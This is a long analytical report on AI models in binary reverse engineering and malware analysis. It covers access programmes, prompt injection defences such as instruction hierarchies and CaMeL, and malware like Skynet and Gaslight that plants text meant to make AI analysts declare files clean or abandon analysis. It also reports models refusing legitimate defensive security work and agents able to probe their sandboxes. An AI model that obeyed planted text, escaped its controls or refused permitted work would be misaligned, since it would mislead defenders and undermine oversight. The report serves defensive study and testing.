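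The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they still share an underlying model, and they cost the same. Fable blocks high-risk tasks such as generating exploits and penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and Opus 4.8 answers those requests instead.

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that early tests recorded about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Both claims can be true if most of the blocks that disappeared were mistakes, but we can't tell from a count of blocks whether they were.

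Mythos 5.2 is somewhat better at finding flaws than Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's next model down. On a test with 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards off. Opus 5.5 is on general sale with its safeguards on. Many defenders would probably benefit more from having those safeguards relaxed than from moving up to Mythos.

Defenders can apply for both through Anthropic's verification programme. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists three tiers, each of which includes Mythos 5.2:

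| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, checking suspected vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

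Access is much wider than in June. An independent researcher with a paid plan and a government-issued photo ID can now apply for Mythos, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The company keeps customers' data by default to look for misuse, and it bans some activities in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

### What the terms allow for binaries

Both companies let approved defenders analyse malware, through Daybreak Blue and Defense Access, but other customers can't rely on being able to do so. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, all users could look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, but safety filters might interrupt malware analysis.

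The terms are less clear about binaries that aren't malware. Neither company's tier descriptions mention binary analysis or reverse engineering by name, though some secondary accounts do. Tech-Now's *OpenAI Daybreak* (2026) lists binary reverse engineering among the tasks that OpenAI allowed verified defenders to do with GPT-5.5, but CyberScoop's similar list for the same tier omits it. For Anthropic's programme, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso* (Blanco, 2026) mentions reverse engineering only for malware.

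Access therefore depends largely on why someone is examining a program, and for whom. By default, Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. It also covers independent bug-bounty research and coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw before making it public. SLYP's work on Windows seems to fit this description. A company that wants to check software it has bought could argue that the program is part of its infrastructure, though the definition doesn't mention purchased software. A security firm that examines suspicious files for clients needs separate approval.

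Business customers can also use Mythos through Anthropic's Claude Security product, without joining the programme. Mythos scans the customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask it to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from giving users direct access to a model, because they can steer it towards harmful tasks. A customer who receives only a finished patch or security alert has far less opportunity to do that.

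This reasoning is sound, but Claude Security scans code that the customer owns. A hospital that has only the compiled firmware of a medical device has no source code to submit. To have Mythos examine that firmware, the hospital would need direct access to the model, which Anthropic considers the riskiest form of access. Organisations that only run software therefore have to go through the stricter process, because the safest form of access mainly helps those that write it.

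Much of the free help also requires source code. Anthropic has set aside $35 million in credits to secure open-source software, and Anthropic (2026) announced free, regular scans for open-source projects in October. The same announcement included a programme that sends engineers to operators of power grids and water systems, which could help some organisations that depend on closed products.

### Refusals that stop defenders

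Security professionals complain that these safeguards often block legitimate work. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, April 2026) gives an example. Helton asked Claude Code to point out interesting patterns in some new settings of git, a common tool for tracking changes to source code, and Claude Code blocked the request as a violation of Anthropic's usage policy. This is one person's experience with an older model, but Axios reported in August that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI acknowledges that its safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

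In SRE-Bench's public runs on binaries, Astra often refused and had no gradable result even for the harmless games. This suggests that a defender with the same public access could have similar trouble examining an unfamiliar binary.

Approval reduces refusals and blocks, but Anthropic warns that members of its programme may still see them for work that their tier allows.

Companies can't easily avoid these mistakes, because a request to prove that a flaw is real can look the same from a defender as from an attacker. Checking who is asking helps more than reading the request closely. But it burdens small security teams, which have to gather documents and meet security requirements before they can use the tools.

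### What Astra found in real systems

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real software and hardware, none with planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Neither solved any in the hardest category.

In one case, Astra reverse-engineered system components on an up-to-date mobile device and found that an app with permission only to read text messages could also change or delete them. The model tested the flaw on its own apps' databases before using it on the target message. An attacker would first need to get an app with that permission onto the phone, so the flaw is less serious than one that can be exploited remotely, but it is still a zero-day in a modern product. Irregular says it is disclosing all such findings to those responsible for the affected systems.

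Another flaw, in a widely used open-source database, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it. This is more dangerous than the text-message flaw, but it is weaker evidence about finding flaws in binaries because the source code is public. Some of the most impressive results from the other models are weaker evidence for the same reason. Mozilla, maker of the open-source browser Firefox, reported that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in V8, the open-source engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

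Spence and colleagues note that Anthropic also treats exploiting binaries and exploiting source code as separate capabilities. The best evidence on binaries still comes from SLYP and DeepBinary's work on closed Windows components and from Astra's results on SRE-Bench.

Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's account of hardened browsers and operating systems, which was part of its case for the Critical rating. The two may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently. In Irregular's browser test, for instance, the sandbox that normally confines damage to one part of the browser was off.

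### Closed source code as protection

Vendors of closed software have long benefited from how hard it is to understand a binary, but that benefit is shrinking. *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Intezer used AI agents to rebuild the source code of three programs, working only from the programs as shipped and the vendors' documentation.

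The best-documented case is a small backdoor that security researchers attribute to the hacking group Turla. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which compiled into a program with 1,072 functions. The original has 1,041, and a comparison tool matched 1,034 of them. This shows only that the two programs have a similar structure, so Intezer separately compared each rebuilt function's behaviour with the original's.

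The other two cases are less conclusive. Intezer got a working copy of the messaging app Slack and added a feature to it, but Slack's client code was minified (shortened in a way that makes it hard to read), and minified code is easier to recover than machine code. The copy of Finder, Apple's file manager, still had gaps. Intezer did not publish the time or cost, so it is unclear how practical the method would be for a large commercial product.

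Intezer advises vendors to scramble their code. SRE-Bench suggests that this would do little against the strongest models, since its protections barely lowered Astra's score. The same protections raised weaker models' spending per point by up to 35 times, so scrambling could be more useful if attackers have access only to weaker models. But it would make the program harder for customers to inspect.

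A large amount of software is at stake. As noted in the first section, 46.5% of the flaws in the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities are in products from vendors that release no source code. Spence and colleagues also cite a Google finding that more than 48% of the zero-days used by attackers in 2025 targeted proprietary enterprise software. Attackers were therefore already finding ways into closed products, though these figures don't show how many of the flaws were found by studying binaries or how many involved AI.

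### Attackers need one flaw

Customers also gain from these tools, because they can inspect closed programs without the vendor's help. But a customer who finds a flaw usually can't repair it properly. They can turn off the affected feature, keep the program away from the internet or stop using it. For a lasting repair, the vendor has to change the source code, test the result and send it to everyone. Rebuilding a whole program, as Intezer did, is not yet a realistic alternative, since the customer would have to maintain the copy.

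False alarms also make more work for defenders than for attackers. Suppose a model produces 100 reports about a product, and 70 are correct, roughly the rate Palo Alto Networks seems to have had. The vendor has to check all 100 and fix the 70 real flaws. An attacker checking the reports in random order would need, on average, (100 + 1) / (70 + 1) ≈ 1.4 checks to find a real flaw.

Most real flaws are of limited use to an attacker, though. In DeepBinary, only about 26% of the flaws seemed likely to let someone run code or gain privileges. If the same share applied here, about 18 of the 100 reports would be useful, and the attacker would need about five checks to find one. The attacker would still have to build a working exploit. With its safeguards off, Astra turned known flaws into exploits 42.4% of the time on the ExploitGym test.

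The attacker's advantage shrinks as vendors repair more flaws, because fewer are left to find. A vendor can also search for flaws before releasing a product, and has access to the source code, the build files and the people who wrote the program.

A patch creates its own risk, because it reveals something about the flaw it fixes while customers who haven't installed it remain exposed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, models were far better at picking out the flawed function in decompiled code when they had a description of the flaw and the patch. Attackers have less to work with when a closed-source vendor doesn't publish the lines it changed, but they can still compare the old and new versions of the program.

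Newer models are also much better at exploiting recently published flaws. OpenAI tested exploit development on vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The result suggests that customers have less reason to assume a published flaw will be too hard to exploit, though the test doesn't measure how soon real attacks follow a patch.

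### More flaws than vendors can repair

Project Glasswing found more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, a summary of a Reuters report. Even if each one took only a day to check, repair and test, one person working 220 days a year would need about 450 years to get through them.

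Anthropic acknowledged in October that the project had not yet reduced the risk enough, though finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever. Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also see fixing vulnerabilities as the bottleneck.

Outsiders who find a flaw in closed software can only send the vendor a report, whereas open-source projects can also accept a patch from anyone, although a volunteer still has to review it. Giving more people access to Mythos would therefore mean more reports for the same engineers at those vendors. A good reason to let approved defenders write proofs of concept is that these show the engineers which reports are real.

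### Restricted models and open ones

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its maker can't check who is using it, and users can remove its safeguards. Ghidra is also free. Restrictions on Astra and Mythos can therefore keep the best tools from attackers, but not all capable ones.

How much this matters depends on the task. When DeepBinary's models had to find flaws in the Windows kernel with little guidance, GPT-6 Sol found about six times as many as the best model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, Chinese companies that usually publish their models' weights. This gap supports restricting the leading models. But the weaker models also found real flaws in one of the most heavily examined products in the world, so an attacker who needs only one flaw may not need the best model.

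The gap is also smaller when the task is well defined. Moonshot's Kimi K3 matched the best human analysts on two small programs, and Qwen 3.6 improved greatly when using search instructions from a stronger model. If someone publishes good instructions for finding a type of flaw, a weaker model may be able to follow them.

Anthropic presents restricted access as a way to give defenders time. Project Glasswing was meant to let them find and repair flaws before comparable models became generally available or reached attackers. This argument is strongest for vendors that use the time well, because they can search their own source code with Mythos while most attackers have only the binary and a weaker model.

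The argument is much weaker for products whose vendors don't search for flaws or have stopped issuing updates. These vendors' customers gain nothing from the delay unless they can examine the binaries themselves, which requires the same relaxed safeguards. Quick approval for binary analysis would help them more than a stronger model. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is a reasonable start, but clearer terms for people who examine software they didn't write would also help.

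## The British warning that prompt injection is not like SQL injection

If more defenders use language models to examine compiled programs, those models will read more files from attackers, any of which can contain a prompt injection. Engineers already know how to stop SQL injection, an older, similar-looking attack in which an outsider's text becomes part of a database command. In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned them not to expect the same success with prompt injection. The warning appeared in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research.

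### How databases keep commands and data apart

SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. Suppose a staff directory lets people search by surname, and the website pastes whatever they type into a ready-made command. A search for Lopez produces this:

```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'Lopez'
```

The quotation marks tell the database where the name starts and ends. A search for O'Brien produces this:

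```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = 'O'Brien'
```

The apostrophe in O'Brien ends the name after the O. The database then treats `Brien'` as part of the command and returns an error because it isn't valid SQL. This can happen by accident, but an attacker could choose text so that the leftover part is a working command. David C notes that this can expose or alter a whole database.

The cure is a parameterised query, in which a placeholder stands for the name:

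```sql
SELECT phone FROM staff WHERE surname = ?
```

The program sends this template first, and the database parses the command. Then the program sends the name separately. By then the command can't change, so the database treats every character of the name, including the apostrophe, as something to look up, without anyone having to check whether the name is malicious.

The fix for SQL injection did not end the problem quickly. David C recalls that the attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, because few websites had protected themselves. He fears that companies now adding AI to their products will repeat the pattern.

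Processors enforce a similar separation in memory. In the first section's example, an overlong name spills into neighbouring memory, and an attacker could try to put machine code in that name. Modern operating systems mark areas that hold data as non-executable, so the processor will not run anything stored there, even if the bytes are valid instructions.

By 1997 attackers had a way around this. They used the overflow to send the program into useful code that was already in memory, so their data could still affect which code ran even though it could no longer run as code itself.

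David C uses ARM's Memory Tagging Extension as his hardware example. Non-executable memory is a closer parallel, because ARM's extension mainly checks whether a pointer matches the memory it is used on, not whether that memory holds code or data.

### Why a language model has no placeholder

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of tokens, and it predicts the next token from the whole sequence. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application, the model may approve it.

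The software around a model marks which text came from a tool, as Bolin explained for OpenAI's coding agent. These markers resemble SQL placeholders, which prevent a database from executing a parameter, whatever it contains. But a model processes the marker and the marked text in the same way as everything else, and it has only learned from examples to give such text less authority. Training can make this habit very reliable, but nothing in the model enforces it.

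David C writes that models make no distinction between data and instructions. That is true of how they process text, but it understates how differently a well-trained model can treat them. The conclusion still seems right, because a low failure rate doesn't guarantee that a model will never follow instructions hidden in data. That December, OpenAI also admitted that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

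### What the NCSC recommends instead

David C suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that has more authority than the person making a request and wrongly uses it on that person's behalf. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six agencies from five countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

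Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy. David C argues that nobody can fully fix a language model, so designers should limit the damage it can do when someone fools it. The post has four recommendations:

- Developers and the managers responsible for the risk should know that some of it will remain.
- Ordinary software, not another model, should restrict what the system can do.
- Developers should make attacks harder, for example by marking outside text as data.
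- Operators should log the model's activity and look into failed tool calls, which may be an attacker's early attempts.

David C writes that the most important step in designing such a system is to understand that the model is inherently confusable. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can use. If they can't accept the result, he says, they may need to do the job without a language model. He also warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a message endlessly.

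One rule in the post, which comes from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model reads material from someone, its privileges should drop to what that person would have. This rule is very strict for binary analysis, because an agent that reads suspected malware should have no more access than its owner would give the malware's author. In practice, the agent should run on a disposable machine with nothing valuable on it.

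*NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC later gave similar advice, telling organisations in August not to rely only on a model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommended running agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment), blocking network connections by default and using credentials that soon expire. It also warned that agents may find weaknesses in these controls. This is a particular concern with agents that can find unknown flaws in Windows, because they may also be able to find them in their sandbox.

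The six agencies, which include the NCSC, are more cautious still and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It is hard to say whether malware analysis qualifies, because the material is extremely hostile but may have little to harm on a well-isolated machine.

### Why compiled programs extend the risk

Suppose a company asks an agent whether an installer from an unfamiliar vendor is safe.

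The installer may be deliberately malicious. A malware analyst's agent often gets a file because someone suspects it, whereas an email assistant reads mostly legitimate mail. Malware authors expect analysts to examine their code, and researchers have already found samples containing text aimed at AI systems.

Text from the installer then reaches the model through a tool that the company trusts. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes the tool that creates a record from the person who controls its contents. If the agent bases a function name or a note on a string from the installer and saves it, the attacker's idea can look like the agent's own finding when the agent reads it later.

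A recruiter who doubts a model's score can read the CV, but checking the agent's account of a binary takes a specialist. Even the best human analysts in the study by Doria and colleagues needed most of an hour or more for a small program. The company is using an agent largely to avoid that work, so it will probably read the report without checking the binary.

The agent may also be able to do serious damage. Radey and colleagues found that some reverse-engineering agents could run any command the model generated. If such an agent works on an analyst's ordinary computer, it may be able to reach the analyst's files, passwords and logged-in accounts. It also has a legitimate reason to run the installer, and an injection that caused it to do so outside the virtual machine would let the malware run directly on the analyst's computer.

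Finally, the agent's verdict may decide whether the installer is allowed to run. In that case the attacker only needs the agent to report that the file is harmless. Similarly, the candidate in the CV example wants only a good score. Taking away the agent's tools doesn't reduce this risk, because the agent can still give a verdict without them.

A company could reduce the risk by letting the agent block files but never release them. People would then have to review every blocked file, and false alarms could add a lot of work. In BinaryAudit's launch tests, models flagged 28% of clean programs.

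### Is this just another file format?

These attacks use the same mechanism as ordinary indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in outside material. A string in a program and a hidden line in a CV reach the model by the same route and exploit the same weakness. Using binaries isn't new either. Santos-Grueiro credits Crawford and colleagues with showing earlier that text added to C programs can survive compilation and decompilation and mislead an agent connected to Ghidra.

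The main difference is reach. Each condition in the installer example can occur elsewhere, but binary analysis often combines them, and a binary, unlike a CV, can act once it runs. A mistake can also spread further, because a file that fools a widely used malware scanner could get into every organisation that relies on it, while a candidate who fools a screening model gets one interview.

False evidence is the most likely to be a new kind of problem. Suppose a harmless program contains a label suggesting that it steals passwords. The label doesn't instruct the model to do anything, but the model may report the theft as fact. The same label can appear in the list of strings, the decompiled code and an automatic summary, so that one planted phrase looks like three separate findings. A model that never followed instructions in a binary could still repeat its false claims, so defences against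 injected instructions wouldn't be enough.

This differs from prompt injection, but it isn't a new kind of deception. A CV can list a degree the candidate never earned, and malware misled analysts long before language models existed. So the sceptic is largely right about the kind of attack, but that doesn't justify treating a malware-analysis agent like an email assistant.

### Training models to rank instructions

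AI companies train models to follow a ranking, usually called an instruction hierarchy, that puts system messages first, then developer messages, user messages, and text from tools. If a tool's output contains an instruction that conflicts with the user's request, the model should ignore that instruction.

This is hard to teach. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge* that a model may fail a test because it misunderstood a complicated instruction, not because it obeyed the wrong source, and that it may also learn to refuse too much. Their training method raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. OpenAI reports that the score for conflicts between system and user messages rose from 0.84 to 0.95, but the score for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. The model also did slightly worse on two measures of how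 much people or graders liked its answers.

Newer models do much better. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results from OpenAI's own tests and from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The benchmark's attacks come from a public competition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the competition as a search for hidden instructions that make agents leak data, destroy files or spend money.

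| Indirect attacks that succeeded | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests, per attempt | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan, at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

The success rate fell 18-fold in OpenAI's tests but only about threefold in Gray Swan's. Differences in how the tests count attempts don't explain the gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the Gray Swan results would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, still a much smaller improvement than OpenAI found. A more likely explanation is that OpenAI's tests also use GPT-Red, so Astra had been trained against similar attacks. The Gray Swan figures are probably a better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attacks.

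Anthropic's results are better still. The Decoder reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases on a Gray Swan benchmark, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It also reports that they succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios. The two companies may have used different versions of the benchmark, so these figures don't show that Opus 5 is safer than Astra. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on the outside benchmark.

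Even a very low success rate can matter to someone who examines many hostile files. For illustration, if 1,000 files each contained one attack with a 0.6% chance of success, about six attacks would succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that such percentages measure success in tests, not the chance of a real breach.

The success rate of attacks also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Even with the safeguards, 57.1% of attacks succeeded within 200 attempts. Gray Swan's scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools, so a good score on them may not carry over to an agent reading decompiler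 output.

More capable models are not automatically safer. *AgentSys* (2026) argues that models become easier to fool as they get better at following instructions. In OpenAI's August tests, Sol fell for slightly more indirect attacks than its weaker relative Luna, which failed 2.94% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models in 41,824 runs and found that greater capability did not by itself make them robust. But Astra is both more capable and more robust than Sol, which suggests that targeted training can outweigh any added vulnerability that comes with greater capability.

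### Marking and filtering untrusted text

Developers can also change how outside text looks to the model. One method, spotlighting, marks or encodes the text so that its origin is obvious. Another repeats the user's request after the text. In the *INFUSE* tests, strengthening the agent's instructions was the best single defence, though its effect on ordinary work varied between models.

Marking is easier with binaries than with many other materials, because the software can mark everything that comes from the file. But the model can't ignore the marked text, because the analyst needs the model to read it closely. Santos-Grueiro found that presenting a binary's contents purely as data reduced unsafe proposals but did not eliminate them. Attackers can also adapt their text to a known defence, and *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites research in which attackers got past several defences.

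Some filters remove anything that looks like an instruction before the model sees it, which makes them a poor fit for malware. In an email this may do little harm, but malware is full of commands, and those are often what the analyst is looking for. An injected message is also evidence, since ordinary software has little reason to address an AI analyst. Deleting it would protect the model but hide one of the best signs that the file is malicious.

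### CaMeL: choosing the actions first

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, doesn't rely on the model to resist bad instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that the design divides the work between two models. A planner sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program setting out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and can check security rules before every tool call.

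For the installer, the planner might write something like this:

```python
for f in list_functions("installer.exe"):
    if uses_network(f):
        notes = quarantined_model("Summarise this function", decompile(f))
        add_to_report(f, notes)
```

This is close to a parameterised query, because the planner fixes the steps before any text from the installer arrives. A string in the installer can't make the agent email the report to a stranger, since the planner's program contains no step that sends email.

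Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, with 949 attacks for each model and setup. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

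On average, CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, but nearly all of the reduction came from two older models. Few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that GPT-5.5's perfect result may be due to the attacks in the benchmark rather than general immunity. CaMeL's main advantage for a new model is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

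The few attacks that still succeeded crossed from one agent to another. In a demonstration, a user asked the agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained an injected instruction, and the coordinating agent put its summary into a message to a third. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the data to an outside address. Each agent had followed CaMeL's rules. Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension, fixes this by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

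Teams of agents that search for vulnerabilities could have the same weakness. Microsoft uses more than 100 specialised agents on its own code, and SLYP's confirmation step starts from a written report about the suspected flaw. If one agent's report on a hostile binary becomes another agent's instructions, those instructions can include text from the binary.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. In a separate test on industrial tasks, it lowered success rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered them by a further 3.2 points on average. Success rates drop partly because the planner has to write its program before seeing any results.

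This restriction could hamper reverse engineering more than most work, because analysts usually decide what to examine next from what they have just found. In BinaryAudit's lighttpd example, Opus 4.5 found the backdoor only after a search of the text strings failed and it tried something else. A planner can include alternatives in its program, but it can't cover everything that an unfamiliar binary might contain.

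The installer can still influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. If the installer's author disguises the network code so that `uses_network` misses it, the agent never examines that code. This resembles the attacks on non-executable memory, where attackers couldn't add code but could affect which existing code ran.

CaMeL offers much less protection for the verdict. The quarantined model still has to read the installer's text, and an injection could cause it to describe a dangerous function as harmless. CaMeL's security rules can stop the agent from sending that description to the wrong person, but they can't check whether it is true.

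## Skynet and Gaslight: malware that addresses the AI analyst

Malware authors already plant text in their programs for AI analysts to read. Security companies have described two compiled examples, a year apart: Skynet, an unfinished Windows program, and macOS.Gaslight, a full-featured spying tool for Macs. Nobody has published evidence that either one fooled a model.

### Skynet: a request for a clean verdict

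In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a Windows program to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many security products. Strings in the file suggest that its author called it Skynet. According to Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), the program contained text meant to make an AI model drop its task and declare the file harmless.

The rest of the program was crude. It checked for signs that it was running in a virtual machine, read a few sensitive files, including a private login key, and set up a connection through Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. But it printed the stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research suspected it was a test or one part of something larger, and could only guess why the author had included the message.

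The researchers tried the sample on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, after checking that the models could do no damage if the text worked. Both models ignored the text and continued the analysis. The test was very small, with one reported result per model and both models from the same company, so it doesn't show that this kind of attack can't work. Check Point Research expected later attempts to be more sophisticated.

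### Gaslight: an attempt to make the analyst give up

Gaslight is a much more serious program. *macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a backdoor that lets an operator run commands on an infected Mac. A second component steals browser data, command histories and a copy of the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The program receives commands through the messaging service Telegram and can disguise itself as part of Apple's system software.

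SentinelLABS worked this out by reading the binary. The operator supplies the settings when the program runs, and the sample did not include them, so it is unclear which functions the attackers used. The report names no victims.

Gaslight also contains 38 false system messages meant to make an AI agent treat its own session as faulty, so that it stops, cuts the analysis short or refuses to continue.

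SentinelLABS attributes Gaslight with high confidence to a cluster of North Korea-aligned activity. Much of the published evidence comes from Apple's built-in malware scanner, XProtect, which places Gaslight in a family of detections that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea. A related sample also matches a second such family. The report gives little detail on how SentinelLABS linked these families to North Korea, so outsiders can't easily check the attribution.

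| | Skynet | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2025 | June 2026 |
| Aim of the planted text | A false verdict that the file is harmless | An abandoned or incomplete analysis |
| Maturity | Unfinished, possibly a test | Full backdoor and data stealer |
| Attribution | Author unknown | North Korea-aligned, with high confidence |
| Published tests of the text | Failed on o3 and GPT-4.1 | None |

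Gaslight's aim is probably easier to achieve than Skynet's, because its text only has to interrupt the analysis, not make the model give a false answer about the file. But an interruption is less useful to the attacker than a false answer, which can get the file approved directly. An interruption gets the file through only if the analyst's software or staff accept it without a finished analysis. If they pass it to a specialist instead, the attacker gains a delay at most.

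### How the practice spread

Skynet may not have been the first case. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples belong to four families, all with text aimed at AI analysis. Talos considers FRUITSHELL the first. It is a simple script that gives an attacker remote access and includes a comment describing it as harmless. Over the next 15 months, the comment appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four actors.

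Two other cases from 2026 are Hades, a campaign that put malware in Python packages, and Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program whose creators released its code. SentinelLABS says the leaked Shai-Hulud code carried a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source*, however, reports finding the string in a GitHub account that also held a modified copy of the code. OX Security could not establish whether the account's owner belonged to the original group.

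ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) reports that two security companies described Hades's planted text differently. Socket found material likely to trigger a model's safety rules, while StepSecurity found an instruction to report the package as clean. ESET also describes a newer case, in which the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 attacked a target in Ukraine using a script with planted text meant to make an AI scanner refuse to read any further.

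Many of these cases involve scripts, where a model can read the comments directly. Compilers remove comments, so the messages in Skynet and Gaslight had to be part of the program's own data.

The spread of these messages shows that attackers expect AI tools to read their files. It is weak evidence that the messages work, because adding one takes almost no effort and an attacker may include it just in case.

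### Attempted and successful injections

An attempted injection is text that an attacker places where a model will read it. The injection succeeds only if the text changes what the model does.

Some accounts of Gaslight blur this difference. OECD's *North Korea-Linked Gaslight Malware Uses Prompt Injection to Evade AI Analysis* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, says the messages cause AI tools to misinterpret or abort their analysis, "enabling data theft and system compromise". SentinelLABS says only that the attackers built the messages for that purpose. It gives no success rate and describes no trial against a real analysis system, and nobody else appears to have published either.

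When SentinelLABS published its report, the conventional scanners on VirusTotal still did not detect Gaslight. This isn't evidence that the injection worked, because those scanners don't treat text in a file as instructions.

Talos has published a success rate for four other malware families. According to Fetterman, the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The average across all techniques would be lower. The 35% figure can't safely be applied to Gaslight, because its text may differ from the texts in those four families.

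Attacks on AI systems that review security alerts have been less successful. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) planted instructions in log entries that an attacker could write to, such as command lines, and compared each case with the same case without the planted text. When half of the available places contained planted text, Gemini 4 encountered it in seven cases and a smaller model, Flash-Lite, in 13. Neither model closed a case because of it.

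The researchers then put text everywhere they could in the attack's own log entries. Gemini 4 closed no cases. Flash-Lite closed one because of the text, but kept open three that it would otherwise have closed.

These samples are too small to show that the newer models are safe. If planted text worked 35% of the time and the cases were independent, it would still fail seven times in a row about 5% of the time (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). The messages were also fixed, which the study calls a weak test. An attacker who can try different messages against a known scanner might do better.

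There is one informal trial of Hades. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* reports that someone asked Anthropic's Fable to scan the file, and the chat paused. The article acknowledges that this was not a scientific test. The planted text may have caused the pause, but Fable also restricts some security work, so the malware itself could have caused it. Submitting the same file without the planted text would have helped separate the two explanations.

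*TRIAGE-CPG* (2026), a study of AI malware analysis, compared eight models on Windows programs and assumed that none of the files contained text meant to manipulate the models. Its results therefore can't show how the models would handle a file like Skynet. RARE-Bench, the subject of the next section, measures the effect of misleading content under controlled conditions.

### An unfinished analysis is not a clean result

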